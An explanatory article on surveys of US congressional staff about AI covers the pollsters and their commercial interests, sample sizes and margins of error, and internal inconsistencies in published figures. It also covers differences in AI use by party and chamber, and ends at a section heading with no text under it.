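# Surveys of US members of Congress and congressional staff on AI

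## Congressional offices and the polls that question them

The United States Congress has 535 voting members, 435 in the House of Representatives and 100 in the Senate. They vote on any federal law about artificial intelligence (AI), but aides do much of the work of writing and reading the bills. Since 2023 a few pollsters have asked those aides how they use AI, what worries them about it, which rules they would like and which they expect Congress to pass. The polls are small and most are by-products of commercial work, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing who works in a congressional office and who runs the polls.

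### Who works for Congress

Pollsters usually put the number of congressional aides at about 12,000, as in PR Newswire's *Majority of Congressional Aides Reject the Increasing Use of Profanity* (2026), a press release about one of the polls. A more careful count in 2017 produced a lower number. The Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group, which studies how well Congress can do its job, tried to reach every professional in Washington who worked for a member, a committee or a party leader, and sent out 8,485 questionnaires. It did not write to aides in members' home districts and states, which probably explains much of the difference. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights gives a figure of 30,000 in its *Frequently Asked Questions for the Congressional Workplace Survey*, but that figure includes the Capitol Police, the Library of Congress and unpaid interns.

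Most aides work in one member's personal office, which is run by a chief of staff. A legislative director supervises the aides who follow particular subjects, draft bills and brief the member before a vote. A communications director or press secretary handles the member's public statements. Committees have their own staff under a staff director, with separate teams for the majority and minority parties. These aides prepare hearings and negotiate the text of bills in the committee's field. Party leaders also have offices, and they have a large say in what reaches a vote.

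Each congressional office is more or less its own employer. Roll Call's *Living paycheck to paycheck a reality for some Hill staffers, survey finds* (2022) uses the term "pseudo-fiefdoms" for them, and an aide told The New Republic that every office is "kind of like its own company". Two legislative directors may therefore do different jobs under different rules, including on AI tools.

Expert help has also become scarcer. Noveck (2025) testified to the House that committee staff was roughly 40 percent below its 1980 level, and that in-house expertise at the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office was 45 percent below its mid-1970s level. Members' aides turn to these agencies when a subject is beyond their own knowledge, as AI often is.

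### Why pollsters ask the staff

Members of Congress are hard to poll because any answer can become a headline, and those without a settled view of AI have little reason to form one for a questionnaire. In 2026 a journalist at NOTUS, a Washington news site, sorted 256 members by their public attitude to AI and wrote to ask whether the labels were accurate. Ten members agreed to an interview and 38 more sent statements. Communications aides made many of the complaints about the labels.

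Aides will answer more freely if their names aren't published, and they have influence of their own. When Bresnahan, Palmer and Sherman, the founders of the newsletter company Punchbowl News, started their poll of senior aides in 2021, they described them as gatekeepers and, in many cases, the real decision makers. The founders were promoting their poll, but the claim is plausible because a chief of staff who thinks a bill is a waste of time can keep it off the member's desk.

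Aides can misjudge what other people think. Hertel-Fernandez and Stokes (2022) surveyed senior congressional staffers and found that they systematically misjudged the opinions of their members' constituents. Staffers who relied on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions, and staffers also tended to assume that the public shared their own views. The study did not examine how well staffers know their own members' positions, which should be much easier to know than a whole district's because aides talk to their members every week. But when a member has barely discussed a subject, aides may well assume that the member agrees with them.

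### AI on the congressional agenda

Much of the legislative argument is about preemption, where federal law overrides state law. Here it would stop states from enforcing some or all of their own AI rules, whether or not Congress replaced them with a national standard. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term covers different models from one year's poll to the next. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control over AI. It is much narrower than "risks of AI", which may also bring to mind fraud, faked images or lost jobs.

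In 2023 Congress was mostly trying to learn about AI, and the two parties worked together. NOTUS reports that Nancy Pelosi, who had just stepped down as Speaker of the House, told a new colleague that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. The Senate's working group consulted more than 150 experts before it published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats produced 85 recommendations at the end of 2024. Federal preemption of state AI laws then became divisive. In mid-2025, 99 senators voted against a moratorium on state AI regulation (Jackson, *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order that told agencies to challenge "onerous" state rules and called on Congress to override them (Legis1, *AI on Capitol Hill*). The White House sent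 Congress its own framework on 20 March 2026 (Axios, *AI+ Government*, 2026), and lobbyists then shifted their attention to Congress (Bloomberg Government, *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress*, 2026). That spring the AI company Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because of its skill at exploiting security flaws, which renewed Congress's attention to AI, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. In June two House members, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, put forward a joint proposal that covers frontier AI (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026). By then members' views of AI had largely settled along party lines.

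### The Canvass

Punchbowl News runs The Canvass, a survey of congressional staff, with LSG, a Washington public affairs firm formerly called Locust Street Group. Chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors, press secretaries and staff directors may sign up, and LSG surveys them anonymously online. In *Year in Review*, Bresnahan, Palmer and Sherman counted 245 Republicans and 201 Democrats who had signed up as of late 2021. Far fewer answer a given round, with 85 responding in November 2025.

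Punchbowl first advertised the poll as monthly. By 2025, according to the methodology slide in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), LSG ran the Capitol Hill edition five times a year, alternating it with an edition for K Street, as Washington's lobbying trade is known. LSG also ran a special edition for both groups that January and published some combined totals from it, so not every Canvass figure describes congressional respondents alone.

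Punchbowl gives free readers the headline results and paying subscribers a fuller analysis. The amount of other material it makes public varies. *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) contains complete tables for one round, with the wording of each question and the answers by party and chamber. For a forecast about AI legislation in April 2026, only a single slide is public, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

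Of the senior staffers in the November tables, 37 percent were chiefs of staff, 25 percent were communications directors or press secretaries, and 13 percent were legislative directors or their deputies. About half had worked in Congress for ten years or more. The Canvass is thus a poll of experienced political managers, only a minority of whom work mainly on the text of bills.

Punchbowl introduced LSG to its readers as an independent polling firm. LSG also offers corporations, trade associations and nonprofits help to "change hearts and minds, move public opinion", according to its profile in Built In's *LSG (Locust Street Group)*. *Creating Impact*, on LSG's website, describes a campaign for a cannabis company built around three federal bills, and another for energy and petrochemical companies. Such a firm benefits from regular contact with senior aides and a reputation for knowing what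 they think. Punchbowl sells subscriptions and advertising. Google sponsored the issue that launched The Canvass, yet that issue reported that aides in both parties agreed on further regulating technology companies, which is some evidence that advertisers do not choose the findings. Commercial interests more likely affect the choice of questions. Most of the November 2025 questionnaire is about elections and party leaders, while AI rules are one item in a list of ten possible subjects for legislation.

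### Capitol Pulse

CNCT (pronounced "connect"), the company behind Capitol Pulse, runs a social and professional networking app for congressional staff. David Tennent, a former digital director for a Republican congressman, launched it in March 2022. Roll Call's *Networking hasn’t bounced back from COVID-19* (2022) reports that he paid for it out of his savings and hoped to earn money from targeted marketing and events. At first, only people with a House or Senate email address could join. CNCT now also sends a daily newsletter with "Congressional Staff Insights", jobs, events and local deals.

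Most of what the public sees of the survey comes through HillFaith, a website for congressional aides led by the journalist Mark Tapscott. HillFaith describes itself as an apologetics ministry, meaning that it argues for the truth of Christianity. Its reports on the survey are a few paragraphs each. For example, *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* gives the answer choices and some percentages by party and sex, but omits the number of respondents, the survey dates and the exact question. The reports also contain a good deal of commentary. *Hill GOPers More Likely than Dems to Use AI at Work* includes an aside about whether "the newbies know something we grey-beards have somehow missed".

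Aides of all ranks seem to take part in Capitol Pulse, since HillFaith reports separate figures for junior and senior policy aides, but the survey's publicity is inconsistent. PR Newswire's *80 Percent of Hill Aides Say Keep the Senate Filibuster* (2025) presents the respondents as senior staff. A few months later, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) gave the average age of the 12,000 aides behind the survey as 27. If the second description is more accurate, Capitol Pulse reaches a much younger group than The Canvass, where only 3 percent of the November 2025 respondents were under 25 and more than a third were over 40.

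The survey runs often, on subjects from profanity to the filibuster, though HillFaith's reports don't give a schedule. Neither organisation has an obvious stake in AI policy. CNCT needs aides to open its newsletter and come to its events, and HillFaith wants their attention for its ministry. Tennent has also said that he founded CNCT partly to show aides how much they share across party lines, so the company has a reason to welcome results on which Republicans and Democrats agree. There is no reason to think anyone has altered the numbers, but the headlines may have favoured findings of agreement over other results.

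### The Penta survey

Penta Group advises companies on their reputations and dealings with government. Three veterans of the George W. Bush administration founded it in 2009 under another name, and six firms merged into the present company in 2022. Axios' *Shamrock Capital acquires Penta Group* (2025) reports that Penta's revenue is more than $100 million, half of which Penta attributes to its AI, data and predictive analytics work. Its owner, Shamrock Capital, says Penta helps clients "understand, engage, and influence" the audiences that matter to them.

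Penta surveyed 2,060 people between 3 February and 20 April 2026, far more than either of the other pollsters reaches, but only some of them came from Congress. The chart in Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) describes the respondents as federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, together with "key opinion formers", whom Penta does not define. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, a news report based on data that Penta gave only to Axios, does not mention the opinion formers, and a newsletter version, Axios' *AI+ Government*, calls all 2,060 respondents "senior staffers". Neither Penta nor Axios gives separate results for Congress, so the survey's figures describe official Washington in a loose sense, and the figures for congressional aides may be higher or lower.

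Axios compared Penta's 2026 results with those from 2025, so Penta must repeat at least some of its questions. It releases a chart or a handful of percentages and keeps the rest for its own use. It also has a more direct interest in the results than the other pollsters do. Penta has a practice that advises on AI, and its article on the survey ends with advice to companies on how to approach the next Congress. A finding that Washington is anxious to regulate AI would help Penta sell that advice.

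### What the pollsters ask

In an own-view question, a pollster asks staff for their own opinions. Penta listed 18 areas, including artificial intelligence, and asked respondents to rank the three "in the greatest need of additional federal regulation." An aide who wants strict AI rules but cares even more about firearms, health costs and data privacy would therefore not be counted in the AI figure.

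A member-view question is about the opinion of the member a staffer works for. In 2023 LSG asked senior staffers how important it was "to the member of Congress you work for" that Congress prioritise legislation to mitigate the potential risks of AI development, according to slides in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. The answers are second-hand evidence about members, and can easily be mistaken for the staffers' own opinions. LSG's 2025 review included two tables on the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Lobbyists had given their own opinion of it and congressional aides had given their member's, but the heading above both tables described what "Canvass respondents" believed.

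With a forecast question, the pollster asks what the aide thinks Congress is likely to do, not what the aide would prefer. In November 2025 LSG asked how likely Congress was to pass legislation in 2026 on "preemption of state AI rules". An aide who answered "very unlikely" might have been pleased, dismayed or indifferent. Unlike opinions, forecasts can be checked against what happens. In September 2025 most senior staffers told LSG that a government shutdown was likely before the end of the year, and a 43-day shutdown followed. But government funding was due to run out at the end of that month. An AI bill has no such deadline, and aides have much less to go on when predicting whether one will pass.

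## How precise the staff polls are

LSG published no margin of error for the February 2024 round of The Canvass, but it published almost everything needed to calculate one. The complete tables are in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill February 2024 Edition* (2024). This round includes a question about AI regulation and is better documented than most staff polls, so it is a good example of how much a staff poll can establish.

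### How LSG made the February 2024 poll

The respondents were volunteers from The Canvass's sign-up pool, which had 446 members when Bresnahan and colleagues counted it in late 2021. Punchbowl does not seem to have published a later count.

LSG's online questionnaire was open from 5 to 23 February 2024, and 118 people filled it in. If the pool was about the same size as in 2021, roughly a quarter of the people in it took part. Most of the 36 questions were about party leaders, the coming elections and pending bills. Respondents also guessed whether Congress would legislate that year on each of 14 subjects, including AI regulation.

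Chiefs of staff made up 28 percent of the respondents, communications directors 21 percent, legislative directors 20 percent, deputy chiefs of staff 15 percent and committee staff directors 6 percent. Of all respondents, 42 percent had worked in Congress for at least ten years and another 29 percent for five to ten. Punchbowl lists 58 of them as Democratic staffers and 60 as Republican, with 85 from the House and 33 from the Senate.

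The methodology slide from Punchbowl News gives the number of respondents, their job titles and the dates, and says that LSG conducted the survey online. It includes nothing about weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily than others' to make the sample resemble the group it represents. LSG evidently did weight the answers, because several figures in the Senate column are 2 percent, and one of the 33 respondents would be 3 percent without weighting.

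On the questions that LSG put to only one party's staffers, the Senate Democrats' answers are all twelfths (8, 17, 25, 67 percent), so there were probably 12 of them. The same reasoning gives 44 House Democrats, 41 House Republicans and 21 Senate Republicans, or 56 Democrats and 62 Republicans in all. The published totals of 58 Democrats and 60 Republicans look like counts after weighting. LSG seems to have weighted each chamber's respondents to match that chamber's real party balance, which in the Senate was 51 to 49, so each Senate Democrat counted for almost twice as much as each Senate Republican. This correction is sensible and reduces precision very little, but LSG did not explain it.

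### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which chance alone would move a result 95 times in 100 if the sample were random. For a percentage, the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of respondents who gave the answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard deviation of the result, meaning the typical distance between one random sample's figure and the true one. About 95 percent of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth.

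The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so pollsters usually quote it for that case. With 118 respondents, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 118), or about 9 percentage points. A result of 50 percent is compatible with anything from 41 to 59 percent among senior staffers as a whole. The margin is smaller for results further from 50 percent. It is about 6 points for the 14 percent who thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation in 2024.

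Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Ohio State University (2025) gives this warning about its own survey of public attitudes to Congress, and notes that weighting reduces other sources of error but does not remove them. In the February 2024 Canvass, the margin is about 13 points for each party and 17 for the 33 Senate staffers.

The gap between the parties has an even wider margin of error, because chance can push the two parties' figures in opposite directions. The margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which is √(12.9² + 12.7²), or about 18 points when both parties are near 50 percent. In the same poll, 67 percent of Republican staffers and 51 percent of Democrats expected 2024 to be Mitch McConnell's last year as Senate Republican leader. That 16-point gap could be due to chance, but the 33-point gap over whether Mike Johnson was an ineffective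 speaker of the House is much too large to be explained that way.

These margins apply to one comparison at a time. With 36 questions and separate columns for party and chamber, a few gaps will exceed the margin by chance. A surprising figure for one subgroup on one question is therefore weak evidence, especially if someone picked it out because it was surprising.

Senior congressional staff are a small group, but correcting for the group's size only slightly reduces the margin of error for a sample of 118. The correction multiplies the margin by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the size of the whole group and n is the size of the sample. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) provides a rough value for N. Its survey, conducted for the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, went to about 2,723 people, most of them in the same kinds of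 jobs as the 118. With that number, the correction factor is 0.978, and the margin falls from 9.0 points to 8.8. If there were only 1,000 senior staffers, the margin would be 8.5. Treating the 446 people in the 2021 pool as the whole group would reduce it to 7.7, but the result would then describe only people who had signed up for The Canvass.

The number of respondents varies by round. The Washington Times (2021) reported 158 for May 2021, and Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill May 2022 edition* (2022) has 173. LSG had 148 in June 2024 and 135 in September 2024. The November 2025 tables cover only 85 people, 41 Democrats and 44 Republicans, which widens the margin of error to about 11 points for the full sample and 21 points for the difference between the parties when each party's share is near 50 percent.

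Comparing rounds adds uncertainty too. A figure near 50 percent would have to change by about 14 points between February 2024 and November 2025 to be distinguishable from chance variation. That calculation assumes that different people answered each time. If many staffers answered both times, a smaller change could be meaningful, but the tables do not show how many did.

### The people who do not answer

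These calculations assume a random sample, in which every senior staffer has a known chance of being selected. The Canvass is a volunteer panel, whose respondents chose to join and then chose to answer. The 9 points are best read as the minimum uncertainty, because the formula cannot measure how these respondents differ from colleagues who didn't join or didn't answer.

Goldschmidt's survey is useful here because she published her response rate. Between August and November 2023, the foundation emailed 2,723 invitations and received 138 completed questionnaires, a response rate of about 5 percent. By the formula, her margin of error is 8 points, slightly smaller than that of the February Canvass. But if the 95 percent who did not reply differ by 10 points on some question from those who did, the poll's result will be off by 9.5 points, in addition to any sampling error. Getting more respondents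 of the same kind would not fix this. Goldschmidt warns that the results are "only truly representative of the survey respondents", although she adds that the foundation's experience of working with Congress supports them.

She also removed neutral and "don't know" answers before calculating percentages, so the number of people behind a figure varies from 97 to 138. If 60 percent of 97 people with an opinion agreed with a statement, only 42 percent of the full sample did. LSG includes undecided respondents in its percentages. In February 2024, 61 percent of its respondents said they did not know whether regulators would substantially change a set of proposed bank capital rules, which suggests that senior staffers will admit they don't know something when a questionnaire lets them.

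A 5 percent response rate is normal for surveys of Congress. The 2017 academic survey by the Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group got 441 replies to its 8,485 questionnaires, also about 5 percent. The group published a margin of error of 4.5 points, which includes the standard correction for a small population (without it, the margin would be 4.7). The margin does not account for any differences between the people who replied and the 8,044 who did not.

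Pollsters can get a higher response rate by being more selective about whom they ask, but the replies may then be less representative of staff as a whole. Roll Call's *Take it from top Hill staffers* (2022) reports that the organisers of the 2022 edition of the foundation's survey approached 400 hand-picked staffers and got 128 usable replies, or 32 percent. These staffers were chosen for their commitment to Congress as an institution.

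### How this could bias answers about AI

Party is the easiest difference to see. Of Goldschmidt's respondents, 57 percent were Democrats and 35 percent were Republicans. Of the 148 respondents to an emailed survey by CQ Roll Call, which publishes news about Congress, 86 were Democrats and 60 were Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Survey reveals wide split among aides on impeachment* (2020). An organiser of a survey by the Congressional Progressive Staff Association told Roll Call that the word "progressive" in the group's name had probably attracted more Democrats.

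Capitol Pulse's samples, by contrast, may sometimes lean Republican. In HillFaith's *A Few Surprises in Hill Aides Closing Views on Biden*, 86 percent of Democratic aides, 10 percent of Republican aides and 37 percent of all respondents approved of the outgoing president. If nearly all respondents were Democrats or Republicans, about 64 percent must have been Republicans.

On any AI question that divides the parties, an unweighted total will shift with the party mix of respondents even if nobody's opinion changes. LSG's weighting corrects for this. For the other polls, it is safer to read each party's figure separately and rely little on the total.

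Weighting by party doesn't correct for other differences between people who answer and people who don't. Capitol Pulse comes from the makers of a networking app whose launch crowd was mostly in its twenties, according to The New Republic. People who install a new app to meet colleagues probably try other new software early too, so the survey seems more likely to overstate AI use in Congress than to understate it. Members of the Canvass pool presumably follow Punchbowl's reporting on party leaders and floor votes. This may make them better than the average aide at predicting which bills will pass, or they may repeat predictions they have read.

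It is harder to guess whether any bias overstates or understates worry about AI. The Canvass has modest protection because AI takes up so little of the questionnaire that few people can have joined to express strong feelings about it. A survey advertised as being about AI would not have this protection.

The Canvass tables count staffers, so questions about members' views can also count one member twice. This happens if, for example, a senator's chief of staff and communications director both respond. The tables do not give the number of offices, so 118 respondents may represent noticeably fewer than 118 members.

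### Checking a poll that publishes little

CNCT does not appear to have published any sample size for Capitol Pulse. Even HillFaith's *85 Percent of Hill Aides View Social Media as ‘Net Negative’* (2025), which offers readers the "full results", gives only percentages. HillFaith's *Most of Surveyed Aides Say Religion Plays Positive Role in American Life* comes closest, reporting that CNCT puts a weekly question to "hundreds of Hill aides". That may be the number of people CNCT asked, with fewer replying. The often-quoted figure of 12,000 is the size of the whole congressional workforce.

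Readers can still check whether the published percentages agree with one another. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86 percent of responding aides chose the federal government over private industry as the regulator of AI. The figure was 88 percent among aides over 30 and 94 percent among younger ones. If every respondent belongs to one of these two groups, the overall figure must lie between 88 and 94 percent, because it is the average of the two weighted by group size. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because the overall figure would be at least 87.5 percent and a reported 86 can stand for at most 86.5.

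Either some respondents are missing from the age groups or one of the figures is wrong. Some aides may have declined to give their age, but if the two age groups were equal in size and half of the aides without a recorded age favoured government regulation, about 12 percent of all respondents would have to be missing. A misprint is a simpler explanation, because two age groups of equal size would average exactly 86 percent if the figure for younger aides were 84 instead of 94.

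The total could also be wrong. HillFaith calls 86 percent "the average" of the figures for Republican aides (77 percent) and Democratic aides (96 percent). Their plain average is 86.5, which is the share of all respondents only if the two parties were equally represented. The 63 percent total in HillFaith's *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes* is also the exact midpoint between the parties' figures, 72 and 54 percent. Perhaps someone averaged the two parties' figures without weighting them by party size, and the true total was higher.

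The figures by chamber, 84 percent in the House and 93 percent in the Senate, make this unlikely. They fit a total of 86 percent if a little over a fifth of the respondents worked in the Senate. With equal numbers of younger and older aides, the age figures imply a total of 91 percent, which would require nearly four-fifths of the respondents to be Senate aides. The mistake is therefore more likely to be in the age figures.

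Other figures fail the same kind of check. In the religion poll, 78 percent of all aides saw religion's influence as positive, but so did 82 percent of those aged 30 and above and 79 percent of those under 30, and the overall figure should fall between the two. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Staffers Are Thumbs Down on Facebook AI* gives no total, but its disapproval figures by party (71 and 61 percent) and by age (62 and 45 percent) can both be right only if almost every respondent was a Republican under 30. HillFaith's age breakdowns are best ignored unless CNCT publishes the counts behind them.

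The party figures on federal regulation are more reliable, even without a reported sample size. The gap between 77 and 96 percent would exceed the margin of error with only about 25 aides from each party, and CNCT very probably surveyed that many.

Showing that the parties agree takes many more respondents. HillFaith found it remarkable that 57.5 percent of Republican aides and 57 percent of Democratic aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules. If 57.5 is an exact percentage, at least 40 Republican aides answered, since 23 out of 40 is the smallest count that produces it. With 40 aides from each party, the margin of error on the difference between the parties would be about 22 points. Republican and Democratic aides across Congress could then be 20 points apart, and the poll could still have found nearly identical figures.

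## How well staff know and use AI

Two polls cover AI use in congressional offices, and their results differ widely. In CNCT's Capitol Pulse poll, 44 percent of aides said they do not use AI at work. In Penta's survey, which included both congressional staff and officials from the rest of the federal government, six in ten respondents said they use it every day. Both polls relied on respondents' own reports of how much they use AI, and neither seems to have tested respondents' knowledge of it.

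### Capitol Pulse on AI at work

HillFaith reports that 56 percent of the aides polled said they use AI "regularly" or "sometimes", and 44 percent said they do not. It also says that "Twenty-nine percent of the regular users are Republicans", and gives 16 percent for Democrats. HillFaith almost certainly meant that 29 percent of Republican aides and 16 percent of Democratic aides use AI regularly, because the literal reading would leave more than half of the regular users in neither party, and Congress has very few such aides.

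The figures by rank support reading HillFaith's percentages as rates of regular use within each group, rather than shares of all regular users. HillFaith reports 32 percent for senior Republican policy aides, 24 percent for junior ones and 29 percent for Republicans overall. If these were shares, Republican policy aides alone would make up 56 percent of regular users, which is more than the 29 percent for all Republicans. As rates, the figures are consistent, because 29 lies between 24 and 32. The Democratic overall figure of 16 percent also lies between the figures for senior policy aides (20 percent) and junior ones (11 percent).

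HillFaith's figures by chamber probably mean that 60 percent of Senate aides and 40 percent of House aides do not use AI. HillFaith instead writes that 60 percent of "the No responders" work in the Senate and 40 percent in the House. Those figures add up to 100, so they could be shares of non-users, but the matching figures for regular users, 27 percent for the House and 10 percent for the Senate, add up to only 37. Read as rates, the non-user figures average to the published 44 percent if a fifth of the respondents worked in the Senate, and Capitol Pulse's figures on federal regulation of AI implied almost the same proportion. With a fifth of the sample in the Senate, the figures cannot be shares, because Senate non-users would be 26 percent of everyone polled, which is more than all the Senate respondents.

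HillFaith did not report the total share of respondents who used AI regularly, but by the same arithmetic it was about 24 percent, which leaves about 32 percent who used it sometimes. The arithmetic also suggests that about 58 percent of respondents were Republicans, though rounding makes this a rough estimate.

| Group | Use AI regularly (%) | Do not use AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | about 24 (calculated) | 44 |
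| Republican aides | 29 | not published |
| Democratic aides | 16 | not published |
| House aides | 27 | 40 |
| Senate aides | 10 | 60 |
| Senior Republican policy aides | 32 | not published |
| Junior Republican policy aides | 24 | not published |
| Senior Democratic policy aides | 20 | not published |
| Junior Democratic policy aides | 11 | not published |

HillFaith's headline, that Republican aides are more likely to use AI at work, goes slightly beyond these numbers. Nobody has published how many aides in each party use AI "sometimes", so Democrats may be just as likely to use it at all. The 13-point gap in regular use exceeds the margin of error if at least about 80 aides from each party answered. The gap between senior and junior Republicans exceeds it only if at least about 240 of each answered, which is probably more than this poll had, but a similar pattern among Democrats gives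 the finding some support.

HillFaith's report is undated. The best clue to its date is that on 3 February 2026 the Institute for Family Studies described a new Capitol Pulse survey on AI regulation. BriefGlance's *Congressional Aides Prefer Hybrid AI Regulation Over Federal Preemption*, a short summary of that survey, also mentions that senior Republican policy aides use AI the most. CNCT therefore probably asked about regulation and use at work in the same survey, in January 2026 or shortly before. However, BriefGlance is a shaky source. It reports that over half of aides use AI "regularly", but the 56 percent includes people who use it only sometimes.

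### What each chamber allows

If the poll does date from that winter, CNCT polled the House and the Senate when they were at different stages of adopting AI. The House had started early, approving one AI tool for research and evaluation in June 2023 and giving 200 staffers licences in exchange for reports on how they used it, according to the Committee on House Administration (2024). It adopted an AI policy in September 2024. A year later, Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that the House would offer staff up to 6,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation then heard that 150 members' offices had licences and that every office could have them from January 2026.

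Senate aides had fewer options. From 2023 they could use ChatGPT and two other chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The Senate first approved chatbots for official data in March 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. So in January, Copilot was reaching every House office while Senate aides still could not put official material into any chatbot. This difference in access could explain much of the gap between 27 and 10 percent.

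The difference has probably shrunk since. In April, the Senate's sergeant at arms, whose office runs its technology, told a Senate subcommittee that every Senate user could have Copilot Chat and a licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT at no cost to their office (Hemingway, 2026, *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*). More than 300 people from 78 Senate offices had joined a working group on AI.

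All three tools are chatbots. AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software instead of only answering questions, had not yet been reviewed. Hemingway planned to look at them in the fiscal year beginning in October 2026, so Senate aides probably still had no approved agent that September.

The official lists don't reliably show which tools people use. House aides are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude but Senate aides are not, according to an interview in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026). Yet Claude was the most popular chatbot among the dozen or more Democratic senators who described their own habits in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026). Senator Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, consulted it on his phone during a hearing.

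Individual offices also set their own rules, and some ban AI outright. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office requires training, forbids staff to use AI for final products such as speeches, and makes unannounced checks, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. House guidance bars aides from giving a chatbot constituents' personal information, making deepfakes, and using AI to decide personnel matters or finalise legislation. But when the Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers in 2026, most said they did not know the rules, and none knew of a staffer being disciplined. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna broke no House rule by pasting a chatbot's reply, including the words "Claude responded", into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill.

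### Penta's much higher figures

Penta's survey of 2,060 respondents probably began only weeks after the Capitol Pulse poll. Six in ten respondents use AI at least once a day. Axios reports that 42 percent use it for background research on policy, 40 percent for writing and editing, and 34 percent for brainstorming. More Republicans than Democrats were daily users (69 versus 57 percent), and fewer said they don't use AI in their daily work (5 versus 13 percent).

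These figures are hard to reconcile with a poll in which 44 percent of aides did not use AI at all. The rapid spread of AI would not explain the difference. In national data from late 2025, the share of workers who used it at least weekly was rising by about 3 percentage points a quarter, and even a much faster rise on Capitol Hill would not add more than 30 points in a few weeks.

The difference in samples is a better explanation, since most of Penta's respondents may work outside Congress. The Washington Post notes that the Trump administration has promoted AI throughout the executive branch, so officials there may well use it more than congressional aides do. If a third of Penta's respondents worked in Congress and 70 percent of the others used AI daily, the published overall figure of 60 percent would mean that only 40 percent of the congressional respondents did.

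The questions may also have differed. Capitol Pulse asked about AI use on the job, while Axios' wording for the daily figure, "use AI at least once a day", could also cover personal use. The Capitol Pulse figures are more relevant to congressional staff despite their poor documentation, though they may already be out of date for the Senate.

Penta also found that 27 percent of respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. According to Axios, this puts AI level with experts and web searches. The rise is too large to be chance if the 2025 sample was of similar size, but a different mix of respondents could explain some of it. The answer is also vague, since it could come from an aide who asks a chatbot for the history of a programme or from one who asks which side of an argument is right.

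### Why Republicans report more use

Among American workers in general, Democrats use AI more than Republicans. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) analysed a Gallup panel of 17,369 people who reported how often they used AI at work. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans used it at least weekly. The gap disappeared once Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, industry and occupation. In the panel, 57 percent of Democrats had a college degree, against 30 percent of Republicans, and Democrats were more often in jobs that suit AI. With the fullest set of controls, the gap could even slightly favour Republicans.

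Aides in the two parties do the same jobs and presumably have similar schooling, so comparing them comes close to controlling for occupation and education. Based on the national evidence, they should use AI about equally, so the 13-point Republican lead needs some other explanation.

Democratic aides differ more from workers in their party than Republican aides do. The share of Democratic aides who use AI regularly, 16 percent, is about 12 points below the share of Democratic workers who use it at least weekly. For Republican aides the share is 29 percent, about 6 points above the weekly figure for Republican workers. These gaps are approximate because "regularly" and "at least weekly" are different measures, but they suggest that something may be holding back AI use in Democratic offices.

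Rank does not explain the party gap in AI use, which is 12 points among senior policy aides and 13 among junior ones. Chamber does not fully explain it either. If every Senate aide in the poll were a Democrat, Senate aides would make up nearly half of the Democratic respondents, and the Senate's lower use would produce a party gap of about 8 points. Any realistic mix of parties among the Senate aides would produce a much smaller gap.

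Attitudes in the office are a more likely cause. Many Democrats worry about what AI will do to jobs and the environment, and according to Bobic and Larreal the Democratic National Committee has barred its own staff from using ChatGPT and Claude. Aides who work for a sceptical member may avoid AI even when no rule forbids it. The *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026), a survey of Washington "policy insiders" by the lobbying and communications firm Avoq, gives this some support, as it found Republicans more willing than Democrats to rely on AI for research and summarising documents. But the insiders are not a sample of congressional staff, and nobody has counted how many Democratic and Republican offices ban AI. Strict offices exist in both parties, and one Republican press secretary complained to the Post that her office's limits put her at a disadvantage.

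Democratic aides may also use AI about as much as Republican aides and be less willing to admit it. Usage records by party would show whether this is true, but the House has not published any.

Penta's party gap is weaker evidence of a difference between Republican and Democratic congressional aides than it seems. Its sample included political appointees, who were probably mostly Republicans because a Republican administration was in office in 2026. If appointees use AI more than congressional staff because the White House wants them to, Republicans in the full sample would show higher use even if the two parties' aides in Congress used AI equally. Capitol Pulse polled only congressional aides, so it does not have this problem.

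Attitudes among Democrats were also changing. Several senators who spoke to Bobic and Larreal had only recently begun experimenting with AI, and Cory Booker was urging colleagues to use it in their communications. Their staff may be catching up too.

### Licences, network traffic and AI-written text

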